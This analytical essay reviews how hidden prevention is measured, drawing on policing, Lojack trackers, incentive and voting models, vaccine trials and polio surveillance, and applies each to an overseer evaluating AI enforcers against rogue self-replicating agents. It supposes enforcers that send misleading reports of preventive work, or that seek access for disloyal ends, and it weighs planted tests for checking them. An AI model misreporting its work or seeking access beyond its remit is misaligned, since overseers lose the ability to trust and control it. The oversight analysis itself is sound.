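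Di Tella and Schargrodsky obtained records of car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994. Thirty-seven of the blocks had a guarded building. After the attack, blocks well away from any guard averaged 0.108 thefts a month. The guards reduced theft on their own blocks by 0.081 a month, or 75% of that average, but made no difference one or two blocks away. This narrow effect points to deterrence, because imprisoning car thieves would have reduced theft on the other blocks too.

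In August, the first month of full protection, thefts also fell one block away from the guards. Di Tella and Schargrodsky suggest that thieves needed time to realise that the guards never left their posts. If so, deterrence depended on what thieves believed and shrank when they became better informed.

The protection cost more than it saved in stolen cars. Guarding one block cost about $3,428 a month and prevented 0.081 car thefts, saving about $680.

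The thieves may also have gone elsewhere. In an earlier draft by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, thefts rose near the guarded blocks by about as much as they fell on them, so the guards had no overall effect. The published version found no such rise. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) reanalysed the data in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*. They separated blocks within three blocks of a guard from those further away, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with the same record of thefts before the attack. Thefts rose by about 0.06 a month on each nearby block, while the guarded blocks did no better than the distant ones.

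Both parts of this result are hard to interpret. The increase comes to about 13 thefts a month across the 218 nearby blocks compared. But on the original estimate, the guards prevented only about three thefts a month across all 37 guarded blocks, so most of the 13 can't have been thefts displaced from those blocks. Donohue and colleagues suggest that nearby blocks may have lost some of their usual patrols, since more than a third of the roughly 200 officers in one neighbourhood moved to guard duty. Di Tella and Schargrodsky had reported, however, that officers from desk jobs and other units replaced them.

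Any deterrent effect would also have been hard to detect in the reanalysis, because its 21 guarded blocks had averaged only about 0.03 thefts a month before the attack, which left the guards almost nothing to prevent. Donohue and colleagues conclude that the data can't settle the matter. The case that guards deterred thieves on their own blocks still seems fairly good, but these figures can't show whether the city had fewer thefts overall.

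### Patrol cars in Kansas City and Dallas

Most police officers patrol by car rather than guard one place, and the best-known test of whether these patrols prevent crime found that they don't. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how police varied their patrols across 15 beats, the areas to which they assign cars, from October 1972 to September 1973. The beats were sorted into matched groups. Five beats kept their usual single car, five had two to three times the usual patrols, and in the other five, officers came only when somebody called.

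The researchers used police records and, because people fail to report many crimes, also interviewed members of about 1,200 households before and after. They found no significant difference between the groups in any of 69 comparisons of how many people had been victims or any of 27 comparisons of arrests. One of 51 comparisons of reported crime showed a significant difference, for a category of sexual offences that patrols would be unlikely to affect. Across all measures, about 6% of comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

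However, the experiment had only five beats in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The differences in patrol may also have been smaller than planned. Police cars still entered the unpatrolled beats to answer calls and drove along their boundaries, and specialist units worked there as usual. The department suspended its first attempt within weeks, partly because officers were breaking the rules. Critics have pointed out that nobody knows how much time the cars spent in each beat.

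Throughout 2009, satellite trackers recorded the positions of all 873 Dallas patrol cars across 232 beats. Sarit Weisburd (2016), in *Police Presence, Rapid Response Rates, and Crime Prevention*, looked at what happened when a car left its beat to answer a call unrelated to crime, such as a fire or an animal attack. Weisburd used these calls as an instrument for police presence, because a fire in one beat should affect burglary in the next only by drawing the police away.

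The published version of *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention* (2021) found that a 10% fall in police presence raised crime by 7%. The 2016 draft estimated 4.6%. When the analysis left out the instrument, beats with more police had more crime, as in the older studies. As a check, Weisburd looked at calls about suicide, mental health and abandoned children, which police presence shouldn't prevent, and found no effect.

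When police presence in Dallas rose by 10%, the chance of an arrest rose by 3 to 5.5%, whereas serious arrests fell in the study of 242 cities. Better-patrolled beats in Dallas would therefore have scored higher on an arrest count. An officer who spends more time in a beat has more chances to arrest somebody, and if many of these arrests were for minor offences, the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weisburd doubts that the arrests reduced crime by incapacitation, since the person arrested would have to have been planning another crime within the hour. The arrests may instead have reminded other people that the police were nearby. Because deterrence can happen while arrests are rising, an overseer can't assume that a high count means deterrence has failed.

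### Doubling patrols on the worst streets

Crime is concentrated on a few streets, known as hot spots, where many police forces now send extra officers. In a randomised trial in Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd found that doubling patrols at hot spots reduced crime by 6 to 13%. In a later randomised trial in Dallas, described by CrimeSolutions, some police commanders received information about where their cars were. According to Sarit Weisburd, patrols increased across the beats as a result, but crime fell only at the hot spots.

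These gains would be worth much less if the crimes had just moved elsewhere. Sarit Weisburd tested for this by repeating the main analysis on groups of about seven neighbouring beats. If offenders had moved to nearby beats, the benefit should have shrunk, but it stayed about the same. Many criminologists had come to expect that streets near a hot spot would become safer too.

The largest test of that belief had less encouraging results. In 2016, Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, improved municipal services, both or neither (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021). The direct effects were modest, and property crime in particular seemed to move to neighbouring streets. In their 2019 working paper, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a reduction in total crime of more than 2 to 3%.

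Homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city, though the evidence is weaker. The researchers suggest that police presence may permanently prevent crimes of passion, while someone with a lasting reason to steal will move to another street. A person who releases a self-copying agent to make money is probably more like the thief. An enforcer that protected one hosting company might then report a real fall in attempts there when the attempts had moved to other companies.

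### Trackers that thieves cannot see

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ayres and Levitt studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can track the car if it is stolen. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid. As more owners in a city bought the device, car theft there fell sharply, while other crimes hardly changed.

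Ayres and Levitt estimated that the buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. The rest went mostly to other car owners, because a thief who can't tell which cars have trackers has a reason to avoid stealing any car. Some of the fall in thefts may have come from incapacitation, since a tracker can lead police to a thief or to a workshop that dismantles stolen cars. But a company that judged the trackers only by the cars they recovered would have missed most of their effect.

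A hosting company with a good but unadvertised AI enforcer might protect its competitors in the same way. A comparison between hosts would then show no difference in attempts, and the company paying for the enforcer would get no credit for the decline.

### What made the effects measurable

Chalfin and colleagues could detect an effect of a tenth of a homicide per officer because they had more than 9,000 yearly records from 242 cities. The Kansas City experiment covered only 15 beats for a single year, and the researchers couldn't analyse arrests for seven of its 16 categories of crime, either because there were too few arrests or because the figures from before the experiment were too erratic. An overseer with two AI enforcers and a handful of incidents would find it much harder to detect an effect. There are enough hosting companies to allow better comparisons, but rogue replication would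 have to become fairly common before anyone could learn much from them.

The overseer would also need enforcement to vary for reasons unrelated to the threat. In these studies, the variation came from grants, a bombing and fires in neighbouring beats. An overseer could create it by introducing an enforcer at hosts in random order. If the most frequently attacked hosts adopted the enforcer first, it would appear to attract rogue agents, just as police once appeared to cause crime.

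An independent record of attempts would be harder to obtain. Victims in Buenos Aires reported 29% of all crimes to the police but 87% of car thefts, partly because they couldn't claim on their insurance otherwise. Weisburd used emergency calls from the public. A homicide usually leaves a body, whatever the police are doing. But drug possession has no victim to report it and usually enters the record only when an officer finds the drugs. Replication by a rogue agent that pays for its server and disturbs nobody is more like drug possession than car theft. If the number of such agents on record doubled, the overseer couldn't tell whether there were more of them or the enforcer had searched harder.

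## Why do overseers reward visible action, and are they wrong to?

An overseer who knew every flaw in removal counts might still insist on seeing removals. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades why employers and voters make similar demands. Much of their work concludes that people can have good reasons to reward what they can see, even when this leaves them worse protected.

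### When an employer can measure only part of a job

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents said teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to money.

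In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so a bonus for one task encourages effort but also draws attention away from the others. For example, a factory worker on a flat wage might put in ten hours of effort and divide them as the employer asks, with five on making parts and five on maintaining the machine. The employer can count parts but can't see maintenance. If a payment per part persuades the worker to put in 14 hours, all on parts, the employer gets more effort but the machine is ruined. If the value of the work is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, it falls from 25 to zero.

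Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract in such cases. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it. They suggest this helps explain why franchise owners face strong financial incentives while managers of identical company-owned stores often get no incentive pay.

An overseer could copy the fixed wage by ignoring removals when rewarding AI enforcers in training and when deciding which ones to keep. But people in the model are assumed to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Whether an AI enforcer would do so depends on its training, and one that was never rewarded for enforcement might do very little.

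Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the job, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. An overseer might assign removal to one enforcer and denial to another, so that rewarding removals would not draw effort away from denial. This would help, but the first enforcer would still have fewer agents to remove whenever the second did its job well.

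### Security spending that voters can't see

The multitask model explains what strong rewards do to unmeasured work. In *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) asks why voters would reward visible work so strongly. His model has three players: voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can spend on visible defences against particular tactics, such as airport scanners, or on general counterterrorism that voters can't see, such as infiltrating the organisation. It may also want to keep some of the money for its own purposes, which economists call rent-seeking.

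If scanners make hijacking harder, the terrorists can bomb a railway station instead, so a defence against one tactic is worth less than it appears. General counterterrorism doesn't have this weakness because it makes every kind of attack harder.

A simplified example shows why voters might still prefer the scanners. Terrorists have five tactics that would each do 100 units of damage, and they use whichever would do the most. The government has 50 units of money to spend on defense. A unit spent against one tactic reduces the damage from that tactic by one, while a unit of general spending reduces the damage from all five by one.

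| Use of the 50 units | Damage |
|---|---|
| Visible defences, ten units per tactic | 90 |
| General work, nothing diverted | 50 |
| General work, half the money diverted | 75 |
| General work, nine-tenths diverted | 95 |

An honest government would protect people much better by spending everything on general work. But voters can't tell general work from theft. If they expect less than a fifth of the money for general work to be spent on it, they are safer demanding visible defences, even though they know those defences will lose most of their value when the terrorists switch.

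In Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters can base re-election only on what they see, so a government that wants another term spends more on visible defences than would make the country safest. This can happen even when everyone is calm and rational, but only if the government and voters want different things. The problem gets worse when the government cares more about rents or less about terrorism than voters do, and when terrorists have many tactics to choose from. With 20 tactics in the example above, the same visible spending would reduce damage only from 100 to 97.5.

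Voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable to the government, for instance by demanding less in areas other than security. An overseer might do something similar by offering a longer contract to the company that runs an AI enforcer.

This result is theoretical, and its main weakness is the model's assumption that visible measures always target one tactic and general measures are always hidden. An undercover officer on an aircraft guards against one tactic but is hard for voters to see, while identity checks at a border are public and hinder many kinds of attack. Voters may lose little by insisting on visibility when the measure they reward is also general.

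In the model, voters also observe visible spending accurately. In Vietnam, headquarters received body counts but often couldn't tell whether they were accurate. The rational case for rewarding visible work is much weaker when the people doing the work also write the reports.

### Disaster relief and American elections

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in more than 3,000 American counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. It then measures how a county's vote changed as federal spending there changed, after allowing for national swings.

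When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness appeared to be an excellent investment. Each dollar reduced damage by an estimated $7.37 over the next four-year election cycle and by about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and depreciation. Both estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the first implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the bottom of that range would more than repay the cost. Healy and Malhotra also point out that the figures are averages. If the government had already funded the most urgent projects, the next dollar would save less.

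Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, but not more preparedness money.

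The evidence only partly supports the idea that voters reward visible work and ignore the rest. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and help for whole communities, only the payments won votes. Clearing debris from the streets is highly visible, but they detected no benefit from it for the president's party. Voters may simply like receiving money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether people would have rewarded preparedness that reached them directly.

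Healy and Malhotra tested some other explanations. Voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term either, so forgetting who paid for a project doesn't seem to explain the result. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the idea that voters cared only about the last few months. Voters also didn't reward larger projects more than small ones. The researchers had no measure of media coverage, and they did not test whether voters struggled to imagine what a disaster would have done without the preparation. Malhotra later wrote in Good Authority that they had no direct evidence of why voters behaved this way.

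Publicity may help disaster prevention win votes. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact. The programme brought local businesses and community leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% better in the counties with grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The programme ended in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where it received credit for limiting the damage.

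A disaster can make people value prevention for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it.

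### Can rational voters get too little prevention?

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who are fully rational and still get too little prevention. These voters don't know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

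A voter who sees a politician propose an expensive flood barrier has to consider why. The politician may be worried about floods, or may have friends in the construction business. If large prevention budgets attract corrupt politicians more than honest ones, proposing one makes a politician look more likely to be corrupt. Honest politicians then have a reason to keep their budgets small.

Voters who react to disasters may also be more sensible than they seem. A hurricane isn't the president's fault, so some researchers have treated any effect of disasters on elections as a sign of irrationality. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) replies that a disaster changes what voters can learn about the people in office. A flood, for example, tests the levees in a way that a dry year doesn't. An overseer might likewise learn more about an AI enforcer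 from one serious attack than from several quiet years, and could reasonably change its mind about the enforcer.

These models show that rational voters could behave as Healy and Malhotra's did. They don't show that suspicion is what actually held voters back.

### Do voters want prevention after all?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024; Journal of Politics, April 2026), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that researchers have misread the public. Healy and Malhotra measured votes without asking people what they wanted. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

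The survey then described a governor running for re-election, varying whether the governor had increased spending on prevention and whether the governor had increased spending on relief. It told people that the governor had paid for any increase by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

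People may support prevention more in a survey than at the polls, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention. Legislatures had put 11 before voters at general elections since 1990, and nine of them (82%) passed, compared with 75% of legislatures' measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have lowered the 82% to 73%. The comparison suggests that prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to approve, which is still more popular than the older view would predict.

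*Myopic Voters* and the newer surveys can both be right. The survey told people what the governor had done, while real voters usually hear about relief on the news and may never hear about a flood barrier. Officials may add to the problem by misjudging what people want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* describes a national survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

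So voters may fail to reward prevention because they don't know about it or because they don't trust it, and the two explanations call for different remedies. For disasters, ignorance seems to matter more. When Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate reasons for putting relief first, they found the risk that prevention money would be misspent less persuasive than several other reasons. But the survey also removed much of the ground for suspicion, because people who read that a governor had increased spending on prevention had no reason to wonder whether the money had gone somewhere else.

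### What an overseer of AI enforcers should ask to see

No one has tested any of this on AI enforcers, but an overseer seems more likely to distrust what it is told about prevention than to be told too little. It can require each enforcer to report its preventive work in full, which is more than most voters get. These reports would be of limited use, because an enforcer that had done nothing could send a very similar one.

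The counterterrorism example carries over fairly directly, with five hosting companies in place of the five tactics and rogue agents moving to whichever company is least protected. An enforcer can visibly remove agents at each company, or it can do hidden work that makes replication harder everywhere, such as tracing the people who sell stolen payment cards. The company that runs the enforcer might charge for the hidden work and do little of it, or the enforcer might do it badly without anybody being dishonest. Either way, the overseer is right to demand visible work if less than a fifth of the hidden effort would be effective.

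But an overseer who wants visible action would do better to look at denial measures than at a removal count. The overseer sees a removal only through the enforcer's report, and the removed agent may have been legitimate, or the enforcer may have let it multiply first. Many denial measures are easier to verify. An overseer can open an account at a hosting company and see whether it asks for identification, or try to start 100 servers on the first day. Identity checks and limits on new accounts also work against many kinds of rogue agent at once, so they are both visible and general, a combination that Bueno de Mesquita's model leaves out.

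An enforcer could often prevent more if it had wider access, for example to customers' payment records or the inside of their servers. But a badly designed or disloyal enforcer might ask for the same access for other reasons. Gailmard and Patty's argument suggests an overseer may be right to refuse if it can't tell these cases apart, even when it believes the access would usually be put to good use. Granting access to the wrong enforcer could do much more harm than building a flood barrier that turns out to be unnecessary.

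Some preventive work will remain out of sight, so the overseer needs a way to check it, perhaps with planted tests, which are harmless imitations of rogue agents. The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose only 10% of an enforcer's hidden effort is effective, and checking would raise this to 50% but use up ten of the 50 units in the budget. In the example, unchecked hidden work leaves damage at 95 and visible work leaves it at 90. With the check, the remaining 40 units of hidden work would reduce damage to 80, and the overseer would no longer have a good reason to prefer visible work.

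## How does public health credit illness that never occurred?

Public health officials also have to justify work whose results nobody sees, and they regularly estimate its effects. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccination programmes averted 154 million deaths between June 1974 and May 2024, about 94 million of them from measles. Nobody could identify all the people these programmes saved. Methods for producing such estimates vary widely in how much they assume, and those that assume least are hard to apply to a whole country.

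### Most cases come from people at low risk

Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox, which concerned how little each person gains from prevention, was based on the fact that a large group at low risk can produce more cases of a condition than a small group at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which is more common among babies with older mothers. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they accounted for about half the cases because they had 78% of all babies. Mothers of 40 or over had at least 18 times the risk but only 1% of the babies, so they accounted for 13% of the cases.

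Rose found something similar in a British study of heart disease. Two per cent of the men had both the usual risk factors and signs of a poor blood supply to the heart. Their chance of a heart attack within five years was 22%, compared with 4% for all the men. Yet 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men, whom a doctor treating only the high-risk group would have missed. The doctor also wouldn't have known which patients the treatment had saved, because most of the high-risk men would not have had a heart attack in those five years anyway.

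Rose therefore wanted to lower risk across whole populations, and calculated that reducing everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. His argument is weaker when doctors have a good drug for high-risk patients and no good way to change everybody else. In *Preventing coronary heart disease*, Jackson, Lynch and Harper (2006) asked whether the argument still applied now that statins were available. They discussed a Canadian comparison which assumed that a population strategy would lower cholesterol by 2% and deaths from coronary heart disease by only 2.7%.

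Small harms are as hard to detect as small benefits. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused fatal complications in only about one person per 1,000 each year. An AI enforcer that checks every customer of a hosting company could also do more harm than good through rare wrongful removals, and no single customer's experience would reveal this.

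### Number needed to treat

Doctors often express a small benefit as the number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between untreated and treated people. Riedmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025) calculated it for COVID-19 vaccination in Austria in 2024 in *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers needed to vaccinate*. Among people aged 85 and over living at home, their figures imply about 257 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people who went without a vaccine that year and 175 per 100,000 who had one, a difference of 82 per 100,000. Using unrounded figures, they estimated that vaccinating 1,215 people averted one death and didn't change the outcome for the other 1,214.

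For people aged 20 to 39, the number was about 2.4 million. The calculation assumed the vaccine was equally effective in both groups, so the number was higher only because young adults were so unlikely to die of COVID-19.

The number of checks per attempt stopped is a poor score for comparing AI enforcers because it depends on how many attempts occur. Suppose an enforcer checks a million customers and stops half of 1,000 attempts at rogue replication. It has made 2,000 checks for each attempt it stopped. If the number of attempts falls to 100 and it still stops half, it will make 20,000 checks for each one and look ten times less efficient. Like a removal count, this score would penalise an enforcer for deterring attempts.

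The Austrian figures also depend on an assumption about how well the vaccine works. Riedmann and colleagues knew how many people in each age group had died, but they did not observe separate death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. They divided the deaths between the two groups by assuming that vaccination prevented 20% of infections and 15% of deaths among those who still caught the virus, which makes the vaccine 32% effective against death (1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.32). When they varied all their assumptions at once, their estimate of 1,215 ranged from 605 to 4,144. The calculation is useful for deciding whom to vaccinate, but it can't be used to test whether the vaccine works.

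### The polio vaccine trial of 1954

A randomised trial can measure the difference in risk without assuming it. In 1954, American researchers tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on schoolchildren. In part of the country, they randomly gave about 200,000 children the vaccine and about 200,000 others a placebo. In the placebo group, 115 children developed paralytic polio, compared with 33 in the vaccinated group. The groups were otherwise alike, so the vaccine had prevented about 80 cases. The researchers could judge the vaccine even though nobody could identify the children it had spared.

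Comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated children outside the trial would have understated the vaccine's effect. About 340,000 children in the same places received neither injection, mostly because their families hadn't volunteered. They developed paralytic polio at a rate of 36 per 100,000, compared with 57 per 100,000 in the placebo group. This is probably because volunteers came from better-off families with cleaner homes, whose children had less often acquired immunity from a mild infection early in life. Using the children who stayed out as the comparison group would have suggested that the vaccine prevented a little over half of paralytic cases, rather than the 71% found using the placebo group.

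Comparing one year with the next would have been worse still. The United States recorded about 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 and about 35,000 in 1953, before any vaccine was in general use. If a worthless vaccine had been introduced at the start of 1953, its maker could have claimed that it prevented about 23,000 cases.

A treatment's effect is also hard to measure once everyone receives it. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if every hosting company ran the same AI enforcer, an overseer would have no unprotected company to compare them with, so the overseer would need to run a trial before then.

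Even with a good trial, researchers can miscount what a vaccine averted. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* examines a popular method based on the difference in illness rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. As an epidemic goes on, more of the unvaccinated have already had the disease, so fewer can still catch it. The method doesn't account for this, so its count of prevented infections includes some that could no longer have happened. In simulations, the error was small for deaths when the disease killed few of those infected, but it could be large for infections when the disease spread easily.

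Many studies also count only the benefit to vaccinated people, and assume that the full benefit is larger because vaccination protects the people around them too. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* found that this assumption can be wrong, for instance when protection wears off, because the vaccine may then only postpone some infections.

### How many deaths did COVID-19 vaccines avert?

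No trial was large enough to count the deaths that COVID-19 vaccines averted worldwide, so researchers have had to estimate them. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, produced the best-known figures using a model of how the virus spreads. Agrawal, Sood and Whaley (2023), in *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality*, compared places that began vaccinating at different times. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) arrived at a far lower total than Watson's team did, and EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* reports both totals.

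| Estimate | Period | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, using reported COVID-19 deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Watson and colleagues, using excess deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million |
| Agrawal and colleagues | January to August 2021 | 2.4 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 2020 to October 2024 | 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) |

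The two estimates differ by more than their totals suggest, because Ioannidis and colleagues covered almost four years, while Watson and colleagues covered roughly one. According to UnHerd (2025), Ioannidis and colleagues placed most of the averted deaths after the Omicron variant arrived, which scientists identified in November 2021. That leaves fewer than 1.25 million averted deaths for the period Watson and colleagues studied, less than a tenth of their lower figure.

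Watson and colleagues first adjusted their model for each of 185 countries and territories until it reproduced the deaths that had occurred there. From this they estimated how readily the virus was spreading at each point in time, leaving immunity aside. They then ran the model again without the vaccines, keeping those estimates the same, and counted the additional deaths. They did not include China.

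The choice of death records greatly changed the estimate of averted deaths. Many countries fail to register COVID-19 deaths, so the higher estimate uses excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. Using excess deaths raised the estimate for low-income countries from about 20,000 averted deaths to about 180,000. The worldwide estimate rose by more than 5 million, although the 95% range around the higher figure is only 19.1 to 20.4 million. That range covers the uncertainty the researchers built into the model, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

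The Economist's *Covid-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20m lives during their first year* called the foundation of this estimate tenuous. Watson and colleagues lacked worldwide records of vaccination by age, so they assumed that every country vaccinated health workers and others at high risk first, then everyone else from oldest to youngest. Only 3.5% of people in Africa are 65 or older, so under this assumption a vaccination rate of 5% would protect most of the continent's most vulnerable people. If some countries vaccinated younger people first, their vaccines saved fewer lives than the model estimated.

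The model also assumes that people would have behaved the same without vaccines. Britain and other rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because so many people were vaccinated. The counterfactual keeps the increased mixing but removes the protection that made it acceptable. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, so some of the benefit that the model counts as lives saved was freedom from restrictions. For the same reason, the model gives vaccines less credit in places such as New Zealand, which had kept the virus out by other means. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't try to guess how governments would have responded. The Economist added that the public wouldn't have tolerated lockdowns indefinitely, which limits how much the objection can reduce the total.

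According to Ioannidis, earlier estimates differed because researchers in 2021 had overestimated how well the vaccines worked, paid too little attention to how quickly protection wore off, and relied on less credible figures for the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. The number of people who would have caught the virus matters as much. A simplified calculation multiplies these assumptions together. Suppose a million older people receive a vaccine. If half of them would otherwise have caught the virus, 1% of those infected would have died and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, it saves 4,500 lives. If a quarter would have caught it, 0.5% of those would have died and the vaccine prevents 60% of deaths, it saves 750, a sixth as many, even though no assumption changed by more than a factor of two.

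More recent work gives some support to the lower estimate on fatality. *Global Estimates of COVID‐19 Morbidity and Mortality* puts deaths from the virus at about 11 million over the whole pandemic and suggests that it may have been less severe than people first feared. The higher estimate, from Watson and colleagues, starts from about 18 million excess deaths by December 2021, some of which the virus didn't cause. When Watson and colleagues tried higher fatality rates, their model estimated that vaccines saved more lives. Protection of unvaccinated people can't explain much of the gap, because 79% of the averted deaths in the model came from directly protecting vaccinated people.

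For the lower estimate, Ioannidis and colleagues had to combine many vaccines, doses and policies into a few effectiveness figures, which they warned could cause substantial bias. David Paton, an economist writing in UnHerd, doubted that most of the benefit came after Omicron. He also objected that both models assume the vaccines saved lives and estimate only how many, without checking whether deaths fell where more people were vaccinated.

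That last objection doesn't apply to Agrawal and colleagues, who used differences in the timing of vaccination to compare death rates in places with more and less of it. Whaley gave Yahoo News the example of Alaska, which reached 20 doses per 100 adults almost a month before Alabama. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports that the main analysis covered 43 countries, where vaccination averted an estimated 1.14 million deaths, about 26% of those that would otherwise have occurred. The researchers then extended the result to 141 countries. That is a large extrapolation, and places that vaccinated early may have differed in other ways, so the total could be well off. But the study is better evidence that the vaccines saved lives than either model, because its method could have found that they made no difference. Its estimate of 2.4 million lives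 saved in eight months is about twice what Ioannidis and colleagues estimate for the whole period before Omicron.

Results can also vary widely between places. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months* removed vaccines from models of four regions during the early rollout. The estimated effect on deaths was about 1% in London, 10% in British Columbia, 16% in Lombardy and 51% in São Paulo. The likely reasons include when vaccines arrived, how many people received them and what restrictions were in force. An AI enforcer could similarly look very effective at one hosting company and ineffective at another because of when it was installed.

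Ioannidis told The Washington Times (2025) that future vaccines need rigorous long-term randomised trials. Without such trials, experts who had death records from most of the world still disagreed by a factor of ten about how many deaths vaccination had prevented. A company selling an AI enforcer could easily choose assumptions that produce a favourable estimate, so an overseer should set the assumptions before seeing the results.

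### How polio programmes prove that they are looking

To certify that a disease is gone, officials need to know that they would have noticed a case, but not how many cases they prevented. Knowing they would have noticed is difficult with polio because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can infect hundreds of people before anybody sees a case.

Polio programmes deal with this by searching for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness in which a limb goes limp. Polio causes it, but so do Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and several other illnesses. Those other illnesses keep occurring after polio has disappeared. Health workers report every case of the paralysis in children under 15, whatever they think the cause is, and send stool samples to a laboratory that tests for poliovirus.

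The World Health Organization expects countries to find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and at least two where polio still circulates or could easily return. A country with 10 million children should therefore find at least 100 cases a year, or 200 if it is at high risk. If it finds only 15, its report of no polio is weak evidence, since its health workers are evidently missing most paralysed children. The programme also expects workers to collect two good stool samples from at least 80% of cases within 14 days of the start of paralysis, so that the laboratory can test for the virus. Independent commissions review this evidence and certify whole regions as free of wild polio, traditionally after at least three years without it.

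The method can still fail, because a country can meet the standard on average while nobody is looking in the places where the disease survives. Nigeria recorded no wild polio for two years from July 2014, and the World Health Organization removed it from its list of polio-endemic countries. In August 2016 new cases turned up in Borno, a state where an insurgency had kept health workers out of many villages. Genetic analysis indicated that the virus had been circulating there undetected for about five years.

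In 2013, sewage samples in Israel showed that wild poliovirus had been spreading for months without paralysing any children. Most Israeli children had received an injected vaccine that prevents paralysis but doesn't reliably stop the virus from multiplying in the gut. Searching for paralysis would have missed this outbreak, and many programmes now test sewage as well.

### Could an overseer do the same with AI enforcers?

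An overseer could ask each AI enforcer to keep looking for something that exists whether or not there are rogue agents, such as the agents that companies sometimes forget to switch off, which go on renting servers nobody needs. An enforcer that reported no rogue agents but a steady number of forgotten ones would at least have shown that it was searching. If it reported neither, the overseer would have reason to worry that it wasn't.

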